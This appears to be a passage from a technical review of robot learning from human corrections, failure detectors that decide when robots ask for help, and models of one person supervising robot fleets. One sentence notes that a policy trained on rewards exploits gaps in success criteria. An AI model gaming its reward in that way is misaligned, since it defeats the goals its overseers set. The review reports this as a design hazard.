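3. Train the value function on everything collected so far. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt incurs a large extra penalty, so for successful attempts the value is minus the number of steps remaining.
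4. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action from the change in value over the next 50 steps, which is one second.
5. Train the model on all the data, good and bad, with a text label on each action that gives its advantage as positive or negative.
6. Run the robot with the label always set to positive, and return to step 2 if it needs to improve further.

The calculation in step 4 is

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t).$$

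Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 300 steps from finishing a box, and 50 steps later it estimates that 220 steps remain. The advantage is $-50-220+300=30$, because the robot has saved 30 steps relative to the first estimate. If the robot fumbles with a flap and the second estimate is 290 instead, the advantage is −40. Amin and colleagues count an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold chosen for each task, usually so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts qualifies.

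TIDE also adds a label to each action, but its label records who acted, whereas RECAP's records how well the action turned out. RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, marking every one as positive whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always correct well, but in the same paper they point out that a takeover is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

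The tests covered making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. Compared with the same model after step 1, the final model more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved failures. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours in one session.

The gains on espresso and boxes came from attempts and corrections together, so they don't show how much each contributed. A simpler laundry task, with only T-shirts and shorts, used only unaided attempts, 300 in each of two rounds, and successes per hour rose by 50%. The operators had found it hard to correct a policy that was already nearly as fast as they were. This is good evidence that practice can continue to help after takeovers stop being useful.

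The role of corrections is less clear in a second experiment. Amin and colleagues wanted to stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar face down, and the robot succeeded in 97% of attempts after two rounds. The main text attributes this result to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix reports that the team collected 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

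### What came after $\pi^*_{0.6}$

Physical Intelligence has since released several successors. In March 2026 it introduced a method that extracts a compact signal from a large model and uses it for fast reinforcement learning while the robot works, whereas RECAP collects a large batch of data and then retrains. The company reports that the new method makes robots faster at precise tasks after a few hours of data. A more general model, $\pi_{0.7}$, followed in April, and in October the company began offering its latest models to outside customers.

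Supervised training without reinforcement learning can also reduce takeovers. Physical Intelligence added laundry data from its partner Weave to the pretraining of $\pi_{0.6}$, and interventions per load fell by 50%. RECAP reduced failures by a similar percentage, but the two figures measure different things.

### Judging single actions

RECAP's value function learns from a mixture of demonstrations, takeovers and attempts by older policies. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALOE* that a value function trained this way can misjudge the current policy. Suppose older policies always failed once a phone sat crookedly above its box, but the current policy has learned to nudge it straight. An estimate averaged over all the recordings would still give the crooked position almost no chance of success, and may undervalue the actions that lead to the recovery.

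ALOE scores short sequences of actions instead of whole situations. For a sequence of $h$ actions, the target for the estimate $Q$ is

$$y=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^h\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s_{t+h},a')\big].$$

The first part uses what happened during the sequence. The second estimates how well the robot would do if the current policy took over from there, with its next actions $a'$ drawn from that policy rather than from the recording. This lets ALOE learn from old data without assuming that the robot will keep behaving as it did. Because $Q$ could overestimate the value of untried actions, ALOE trains two estimates and uses the lower one. The policy then copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage.

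Each policy had 60 trials per task, and the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | Cloning | DAgger | Value of situations (AWR) | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 5 | 43 | 65 | 80 |
| Folding laundry | 15 | 43 | 52 | 59 |
| Sorting products | 5 | 82 | 80 | 87 |
| Assembling a phone kit | 10 | 55 | 80 | 95 |

Scoring actions helped most on tasks that required precision. On sorting, the difference from DAgger was small enough that it could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also tested their own version of RECAP on the phone kit, where it reached 70%. Because this was one task with a different base model, the result is weak evidence of how well the developers' own RECAP would perform.

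### When the corrections are poor

Even a skilled operator cannot take over a humanoid robot smoothly. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a two-person procedure. A supervisor watches for trouble and pauses the robot, and an operator in a motion-capture suit and headset tries to match its pose before taking control. The match is never perfect, and the operator can't feel what the hands are touching. After the takeover, operators spend a while hesitating, pulling the hands back or continuing to fumble from the position where the robot got stuck before they make progress.

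In the experiments, the robot had to wipe handwriting off a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which trained the robot to imitate the takeovers in full, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, despite the additional human help. Its policy often hesitated, as the operators had.

ROVE splits each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage and places a large penalty at the boundary between them. A value function sums the rewards still to come, so the penalty lowers the value of everything before it, including the person's hesitation during adaptation. RLIF places its penalty before the person steps in, which here would make the hesitation look like part of a successful recovery. With ROVE's penalty moved to the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50%. This is consistent with the explanation, but each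 version had only 20 trials, so the difference is three runs.

*ROVE*'s value function also gives more weight to the better outcomes recorded from similar situations, so that clumsy recoveries don't lower the estimate for a position from which a good recovery is possible. ALOE is more cautious because it has to score actions that may not appear in the data, whereas *ROVE* estimates values only for recorded situations.

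Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. Given these results, RECAP's rule of marking every correction as positive looks risky for humanoids, though it may still be reasonable for a two-armed robot with simple grippers, which is much easier to steer.

### The human work that remains

Robots that improve through practice still need people. Physical Intelligence expects the robot's own experience to become perhaps the largest source of training data, with demonstrations used to teach new behaviours and corrections to refine them. Practice can greatly reduce takeovers, and in ALOE's phone-kit task the share of frames under human control fell from 81.2% to 6.0%. But as with Sirius and TIDE, someone still had to watch the robot the rest of the time, and practice requires other work besides steering.

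People have to decide what counts as success. In RECAP, human raters judge each test run on several measures of quality. HIL-SERL uses a classifier to judge success during training, but only after people have supplied examples and checked its errors. The criteria can be detailed. For laundry, Yang and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the gripper closes on nothing or picks up several layers of cloth, or if the robot starts folding before the garment is flat. Success must be judged carefully because a policy trained on rewards will exploit gaps in the criteria.

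The scene has to be reset after each attempt. A scripted movement can do this for a memory card that the arm never lets go of, but Yang and colleagues had a person reset the scene for packing, folding and sorting. When a policy failed or ran out of time, the person also rebuilt the scene as it had been at the failure and then demonstrated how to recover. The ALOE throughput of 92.5 phones per hour excludes reset and setup time. That is fair for comparing methods, but it overstates the hourly output of one robot and one attendant if the attendant still has to reset the scene.

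Someone also has to prevent damage during practice. ALOE's operators stopped an attempt when the robot was about to drop or damage the phone. Software can limit an arm's force, as in HIL-SERL, but that would not stop a phone from slipping out of the gripper. In ReF-HIL, people mark states from which the robot cannot recover, because the method's value estimates for those states may otherwise be too high.

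Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP depends on people for labels, takeovers and resets, and suggest that other models could eventually do some of this work. Yang and colleagues name automated resets as their next step. Both seem feasible for tidy, repetitive tasks. Recognising an unfamiliar danger in time is harder to automate, because the robot would have to detect situations that its training left out.

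Much of this work has to be repeated for each new task. ALOE needed 50 to 150 demonstrations per task, followed by several supervised rounds. For the boxes, RECAP used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. If every attempt had taken the full ten minutes allowed in testing, one round would have occupied a robot for 160 hours. Customers of Physical Intelligence's new service upload their own data and fine-tune the models themselves, so they take on part of this work.

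Training saves human time overall only if the robot then does the same job for long enough. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts an hour and fails twice, and a person needs six minutes to fix each failure. Halving the failures would save that person six minutes an hour. If the training took 160 hours of human attention, the robot would have to work for 1,600 hours, or about 67 days without a break, to save as much time as the training took. A hundred identical robots would save that much in 16 hours, as long as the customer kept using the same box.

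## Tests of robots that decide when to ask for help

Most of the robot arms in the takeover experiments needed a person to watch them, even if that person rarely stepped in. Robot-gated control, in which the software decides when to call for help, could free that person for other work if the software called in time, missed few failures and raised few false alarms. Its performance depends on the warning signal and the threshold for calling, both of which can work well on the tasks developers tuned them for but badly on others.

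### Four warning signals

One signal that a robot may need help is disagreement among several neural-network policies. Developers train each policy on a different random sample of the same demonstrations. The policies output similar actions in situations that the demonstrations cover. In other situations their outputs tend to differ more, and the software can measure this as variance. But the policies all learn from the same people and scenes, so they can also output the same wrong action.

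The software can also check directly whether a scene is new. In random network distillation, a network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce those numbers for familiar observations. The second network's error is usually large on unfamiliar observations because it was not trained on them. A policy may still work well in a new scene, such as one with a different tablecloth, so asking for help whenever a scene is new can cause many false alarms.

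A network trained on earlier runs can instead predict the chance of failure. It can flag a familiar but difficult moment, such as lowering a ring over a peg, that a novelty test would miss. Its predictions are least reliable in situations unlike those runs.

The fourth signal is inconsistency between successive plans. With action chunking, a robot often carries out only the first $K$ actions of a plan before making a new one, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, measure the mismatch as

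$$c_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert a_{t-1}^{K+j}-a_t^{\,j}\big\rVert,$$

where $a_t^{\,j}$ is the $j$-th action of the plan made at time $t$ and $M$ is the number of overlapping actions compared. A policy that has lost its way often has a high $c_t$, but so does one that harmlessly switches from the left block to the right one. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore sample many plans for the same moment and measure their entropy. It is low if the plans form a few tight groups and high if they scatter.

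### ThriftyDAgger's two triggers

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined two of these signals. Their system calls a person if either novelty or risk is too high. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several policies, and defines risk as

$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat Q(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ estimates the chance of completing the task if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues by itself, with later successes counting for less. The risk trigger covers familiar bottlenecks, while the novelty trigger covers places where the risk estimate has no data behind it.

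The supervisor sets a budget $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the robot should call. The software then sets the risk and novelty thresholds so that a share $\alpha$ of the states the policy has visited lies above each. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 10,000 recorded steps, 100 states lie above each threshold. This saves the developer from tuning thresholds by hand, but each trigger gets the full budget. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, together almost twice the 1% budget. If the workplace changes, many more states could exceed the old thresholds.

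The budget also limits the number of calls, not the time each one takes. Hoque and colleagues write the burden on the supervisor as

$$B=C\,(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of calls, $L$ the time lost in switching and $I$ the length of the help. Their system returns control only when the person's actions closely match the policy's and the risk is below its median for past states. This stricter standard prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth, but it makes each intervention longer. During training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions per successful episode, compared with 1.49 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. It needed more than twice as many human actions, however: 43.6 compared with 20.3.

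After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without human help in 73 of 100 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 57, and versions of ThriftyDAgger with only one trigger in 49 each. The additional human actions may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference too small to show which is better. Both completed all 15 when a person could help.

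### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

A budget only determines how often a robot asks for help. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit how often the robot is wrong when it doesn't ask, under one strong assumption. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a large language model. The model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence $\hat f(x)_y$ to each option $y$ in situation $x$.

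Developers first collect $N$ calibration examples, in which somebody has marked the correct option. Each example gets the score

$$\kappa_i=1-\hat f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

which is high if the model had little confidence in the correct option. Let $\epsilon$ be the error rate the developers will tolerate. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least $1-\hat q$. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person. The set of remaining options, $C(x)$, then satisfies

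$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $y$ is the correct option.

Suppose there are nine calibration examples and $\epsilon=0.2$. The position is $\lceil 10\times 0.8\rceil=8$. If the eighth-lowest score is 0.60, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.40. Someone asks it to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.42, so the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to use. If the request had mentioned the plastic bowl, the confidences might have been 0.93 and 0.03, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

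The formula works because the score of a tenth example from the same source as the other nine is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set includes the correct option.

The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the robot then asks for help more often. In deliberately ambiguous kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with one language model and 86% with another. When an arm had to sort toy food over several steps, with a target of 75%, KnowNo chose correct plans in 76% of trials but asked for help at least once in 92%. Calibration also takes human time, as labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences.

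KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan, not the movement that follows. The kitchen robot chose correctly in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also depends on the person answering the robot's requests for help correctly.

The formula depends on the strong assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which distribution shift violates. If the same robot moves to a workshop where the model gives the correct option less than 0.40 in half the cases, the set will contain the correct option only half the time, although the formula will still give 80%.

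### Failure detectors for learned policies

KnowNo needs a written list of options, but most learned policies output movements directly. For these policies, researchers build failure detectors, which assign a warning score to each moment of a run. They usually calibrate the alarm threshold on successful runs, so that the chance of a new successful run crossing it is at most a chosen value. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee what share of failures the detector will catch. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that even the false-alarm limit applies only to successful runs under familiar conditions.

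In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successes, because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. They tested several warning scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50%. The best warning score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat inflated because the best score was chosen after testing.

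STAC, an older detector that compares successive plans, usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished. Sampling 256 plans took it 1.45 seconds per step, while computing FAIL-Detect's best score took about 0.04 seconds.

Römer and colleagues' FIPER raises an alarm only if the scene looks unfamiliar and the robot's plans scatter. It needed 50 successful runs for calibration in each of three simulated tasks and 10 in each of two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. The tests included altered objects and starting positions. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with the alarm time as a share of the maximum episode length:

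| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

FIPER's best-known result, in the first row, uses the sensitive threshold, which has no conformal guarantee. The strict threshold has a guarantee for false-alarm rates that Römer and colleagues set between 1% and 10%. It still flagged 16% of successful runs, probably because the altered scenes did not resemble the calibration runs.

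Vision-language-action models pose a further difficulty because they are meant to attempt tasks on which nobody has tested them. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from the model's internal activity. In simulation, failures on different tasks often produced similar activity, so a detector might learn to recognise failure in general. The physical test used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each. After training on ten tasks, the detector was tested on the other three. It scored a random failure from those three tasks above a random success at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The false-alarm rate also exceeded its intended limit on three of the five benchmarks.

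### Attempts to cope with unfamiliar conditions

FAIL-Detect had a similar problem on the real robot. When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, thresholds from the familiar setting caused most versions of the detector to flag most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues found that recalibrating with successful runs from each new setting helped. But somebody has to supervise the robot in each new setting until it has succeeded often enough to recalibrate the detector, much as an expert retunes a navigation planner.

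In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a failure detector in advance by training and calibrating it on runs with added clutter, different object positions and reworded instructions. On a real arm, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. However, more than half of the test runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.73 for the first policy, higher than the improved detector, and 0.77 for the second.

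Another approach is to change how detectors learn the timing of failures. SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal-looking start. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes alarms come too early or too late. They have people mark when the failure began, but only in the runs the detector is least certain about, because checking videos frame by frame is slow. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, had an AI model do the marking, for about one cent per failed run. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on successful runs and the parts of failed runs up to the start of the failure.

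The tests used 3,180 simulated runs and 399 runs of a real Kinova arm on eight tabletop tasks. The score is the share of failures flagged by the time they begin, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20%. On the real arm, VLA-TuG scored 47.6% on familiar tasks but only 25.8% on tasks left out of training, almost the same as SAFE's 25.1%. Its advantage was clearer on simulated tasks that required an unfamiliar skill, where it scored 39.0% and SAFE 30.1%. An alarm raised just as a failure begins counts as timely, although the operator in the Sirius experiments took about two seconds to react.

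Podolinsky and colleagues also replaced the usual calibration with one that sets two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If the calibration runs can't support both, the method returns no threshold. That happened in four to seven of 14 simulated trials, depending on the targets. When the method did return a threshold, the false-alarm target also held on unfamiliar tasks in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the standard methods. When it doesn't, the developer at least knows that the detector isn't ready, but somebody then has to collect more runs or keep watching the robot. On the real arm, each trial had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs, too few to support any pair of targets in even half the trials.

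### False alarms when failures are rare

A detector can have good error rates and still be wrong most of the times it calls. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 10 fail, and the detector catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes. It catches 9 failures and flags about 50 of the 990 successful runs. That makes about 59 alarms, of which only 9, or 15%, are real. In general, if a share $p$ of runs fail, the share of alarms that are real is

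$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f},$$

where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. With the same detector, the result depends heavily on how often the robot fails:

| Failures per 1,000 runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Between the last two rows, the robot becomes ten times more reliable, but alarms fall only from about 59 to 51. A better policy doesn't reduce alarms much unless the detector also improves. With FIPER's rates of 91% and 35%, 10 failures in 1,000 runs would come with about 350 false alarms. Routine work might cause fewer false alarms than Römer and colleagues' altered scenes.

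Laboratory tests can hide this problem because researchers need plenty of failures to study. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the share of alarms that are real, which ranges from 58 to 71% depending on the false-alarm target. About 58% of the runs in that simulated benchmark failed, so the 58% limit guarantees no better result than flagging runs at random. If the same guaranteed detection and false-alarm rates applied to a robot that fails in 1% of runs, the 71% limit would fall to about 2%.

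In the example with 10 failures, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. A conformal threshold calibrated on the highest score of each of $n$ successful runs can't guarantee a rate below $1/(n+1)$ unless it never raises an alarm. Guaranteeing 0.9% would therefore take about 110 successful runs under the same conditions, many more than most of the real-robot tests had.

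Even a detector with many false alarms may save a lot of time. If each of the 1,000 runs lasts two minutes, watching them all takes more than 33 hours. Checking 59 alarms at a minute each takes about an hour, unless several robots call at once and the requests queue. But the detector misses one of the ten failures, which happens with nobody watching.

### Failures that trigger no request

The robot may have shown no sign of uncertainty before the missed failure, as can happen when an arm reaches for the place where the butter used to be. If the robot's plans all agree, FIPER would not raise an alarm, however strange the table looked, because it also requires scattered plans. KnowNo has the same weakness. If the language model gives a wrong option a confidence of 0.95 and the right one 0.03, only the wrong option remains, and the robot acts without asking for help. Conformal prediction allows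 such errors up to the rate $\epsilon$.

Confident mistakes may be common in unfamiliar tasks. Among the 1,258 failures in Podolinsky and colleagues' largest simulated benchmark, 37% involved the wrong object or control. Not all of these were confident mistakes, but a consistency check has little to detect when a robot moves smoothly towards the wrong object.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that adds a second check for this reason. STAC looks for erratic plans, while a vision-language model watches video of the robot and judges whether the task is progressing. The second check can catch a robot that has stalled or is drifting steadily off course. But Römer and colleagues point out that vision-language models are slow and respond only once the error is visible. SAFE also caught some steady mistakes in simulation, where the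 policy missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement with nothing in the gripper. That alarm comes early enough for the robot to try again, but a similar alarm after it had dropped a glass would come too late to help.

### Robot-gated and human-gated control compared

The most direct comparison comes from Hoque and colleagues' study of ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. With the robot-gated systems, participants played a card-matching game until a robot called. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots throughout. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two older robot-gated systems, call when they predict that the robot's action differs too much from what the person would do. These are averages per session:

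| System | Who decides | Interventions | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots placed 80% more rings than with HG-DAgger, even though the participants were also playing a game. The participants also reported less frustration and mental effort. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people struggled to monitor three robots at once under HG-DAgger. Robot gating did not help by itself, though. SafeDAgger also uses it, but interrupted people twice as often as they chose to step in under HG-DAgger, and its robots placed the fewest rings.

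The study was small and favoured robot gating in some ways. All three robots did a task the developers had built the system for, and a missed failure meant only a lost ring. A person who watches continuously can notice a danger that no detector has learned to recognise, such as a child's hand near the gripper. Human gating is still the safer choice for a single robot whose failures would be serious, but even a mediocre detector may do better than an overloaded supervisor when there are many robots and failures do little harm.

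Future comparisons could also control better for luck. In Hoque and colleagues' study, the robots could run into different problems in each session. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) avoided this by recording a simulated robot's tunnel exploration in advance, so every participant saw the same run until they stepped in.

The two kinds of gate can also work together. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants used a map to supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors, while also checking the objects it had detected in its camera images. When an alert appeared, they decided whether the robot needed help and, if so, placed a waypoint to guide it out of trouble. This lets the person dismiss false alarms, but they will miss a failure that triggers no alert unless they happen to be looking at the map.

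## Models of one person supervising many robots

When robots can call for help, one person can supervise several at once. The number depends on how often the robots call, how long each call takes and how often calls overlap. Researchers at Brigham Young University published a simple formula for this number in the early 2000s. Later models include robots that learn from the help they get, which could let one person supervise more robots over time.

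### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction effort, $IE$, is roughly the time a person needs to get it going again. One robot then takes up a share $IE/(IE+NT)$ of the person's attention, and fan-out is the inverse:

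$$FO=\frac{IE+NT}{IE}.$$

A delivery robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes a tenth of a person's time, so its fan-out is 10. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises fan-out to 19, as does a better interface that halves the interaction time to 30 seconds. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1.

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first timed how long simulated robots could run alone, but this overestimated how long people left them alone. People often stepped in early because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command. Fan-out is then activity time divided by interaction time. This formula agrees with the one based on neglect time if the robot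 keeps moving while the person instructs it.

They tested the formula in contests with cash prizes. In each contest, eight people searched simulated mazes for ten targets, and each person had 18 robots. Fan-out was the average number of robots moving at a time:

| Robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

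Better robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, because much of it is spent thinking, so they calculated it from the other two quantities. The results were nearly the same for all three robots, as expected with identical controls, and this indirectly supports the formula.

### Waiting and switching

The formula works best if robots take turns. Ten delivery robots with a fan-out of 10 would keep one person constantly busy, with no robot waiting, if each called just as the person finished with the one before, but real calls bunch together. If running and interaction times vary randomly (exponentially) around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about two minutes per call. Each robot then runs 75% of the time instead of 90%, even though the person is idle 17% of the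 time. With seven robots, the average wait falls to one minute, but the person is idle more than a third of the time.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo reached a similar conclusion. Their simulation of several operators suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity, since their spare time keeps the robots moving.

Switching between robots also takes time. The person has to choose a robot, work out what it was doing and find the problem before giving a command. If this adds a minute to each interaction with a delivery robot, fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5. Switching may also take longer as the number of robots grows. When Olsen and Wood slowed down the bouncing robots, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, but the calculated interaction effort also rose, from 2.5 to 3.5. They attribute this to the extra monitoring and switching. Their simulated robots never crashed, so people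 could ignore them more safely than they could ignore real ones.

Later versions of the formula include waiting time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) also uses neglect times to predict how well whole teams of robots will perform, but only under certain assumptions of independence. These models all treat the robots' abilities as fixed, so a robot's predicted fan-out stays the same even after a year of human help.

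### Fleet-DAgger

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) models a fleet of robots that learns from its supervisors. In the model, $N$ robots do the same task in separate copies of a workplace and share one policy. A much smaller number of people, $M$, can each help one robot at a time, either by teleoperation or by a hard reset, such as picking up a robot that has fallen over. Recordings of the teleoperation go into the training data, so teleoperating one robot changes the policy for all of them.

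Since the robots compete for help, the software gives each one a priority score at every time step. Whoever is free goes to the robot with the highest score, but a robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free. People finish any reset they have started, and stay with a robot they are teleoperating for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching between robots.

Hoque and colleagues compared several priority rules:

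- The baseline rule sends people only to stuck robots, which they reset without teaching anything.
- The random rule assigns help by chance, with about the same total human time as C.U.R. below.
- Fleet-EnsembleDAgger puts uncertain robots first and stuck robots second.
- Fleet-ThriftyDAgger combines uncertainty with the estimated chance of failing at the task, and again puts stuck robots second.
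- C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk) puts stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those likely to get stuck soon. Early in training it leaves stuck robots where they are, because people can do more good by teaching than by picking up robots that will soon fall again.

They scored each rule by return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_t r_t}{1+\sum_t h_t}\right].$$

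Here $r_t$ is the robots' total reward at time $t$, and $h_t$ is the number of people helping then. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was measured in units of 100 steps. Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 500 tasks and receive 20,000 steps of help. The return is $0.1\times 500/201$, or about 0.25. If the policy improves until the same 500 tasks take only 5,000 steps of help, the return rises to about 0.98.

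This measures how well the robots use help, but it is a poor guide to staffing because the denominator leaves out people's idle time on duty. The factor $M/N$ also means that a company could double its score by doubling its staff, even if the amount of help and the number of completed tasks stayed the same.

### Which rule won

The simulations used 100 robots and 10 supervisors, with trained programs standing in for people as the supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. On all three, C.U.R. completed the most tasks and had the highest return on human effort, up to 8.8 times that of the other rules. Its return also rose over time, so the fleet's output grew faster than the help it received.

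Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with resets but no teleoperation. These are the numbers of completed tasks:

| Task | No teaching | Random | Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | C.U.R. | Supervisor in control throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs | 0 | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Four legs | 33 | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Robot hand | 70 | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

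Assigning help at random produced the best policy for the robot hand and came close to C.U.R. for the two-legged robot. The amount of help may therefore have mattered more for learning than which robots received it. Much of the advantage of C.U.R. during training probably came from returning stuck robots to work promptly.

Another test varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. On the walking tasks, robots fell faster than one supervisor could pick them up, so the supervisor did almost nothing but reset them. A fleet with too few supervisors therefore learns slowly, because nobody has time to teach it. Fifty supervisors achieved little more than 25, and ten gave the highest return.

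In the much smaller physical experiment, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms, which pushed a block to a target in three trials of 250 steps per rule. C.U.R. again performed best, but by a small margin. One problem was that two pushes were often equally good and people chose between them arbitrarily, so the policy registered high uncertainty and requested help it didn't need.

### Supervisors who work differently

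Fleet-DAgger assumes that all supervisors would act the same way. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. It learns an energy function $E(s,a)$, which is low for any action $a$ that a supervisor might take in state $s$. If supervisors go opposite ways around an obstacle, the function can have a low point for each way, and the robot picks one instead of averaging the two.

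Disagreement between policies is also a misleading warning signal here, because one may go left and the other right when both are sure of themselves. IIFL trains two energy functions, $E_1$ and $E_2$, which define policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and measures uncertainty as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1}\big[E_2(s,a)-E_1(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_2}\big[E_1(s,a)-E_2(s,a)\big].$$

This is small if the actions one policy favours also have low energy under the other, so two policies that each allow both left and right will not trigger a call.

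Datta and colleagues simulated 100 arms stacking cubes with ten programmed supervisors that gripped the cube in four different ways. IIFL averaged 26.7 successes, compared with 7.0 for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger. The policy did not change during this test, so the result shows the effect of rescuing robots but not of learning from the rescues. In a physical test with four arms and two people who preferred opposite ways around an obstacle, IIFL averaged 36.3 successes and a return on human effort of 0.71, compared with 7.0 and 0.13 for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger.

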